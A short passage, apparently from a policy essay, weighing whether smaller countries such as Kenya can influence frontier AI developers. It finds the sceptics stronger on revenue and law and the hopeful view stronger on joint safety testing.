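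The evidence on money and law better supports the sceptics, since revenue from the four countries is tiny and none of them has a statute aimed at frontier models. The hopeful view has better support on testing, where Kenya added fraud tasks to an international exercise within a year of joining the network. Both views could be partly right, because a developer might refuse a Kenyan order and still fix a fault that a Kenyan tester found. It would have reason to do so because the fix would cost little and the fault could embarrass it in much larger markets.
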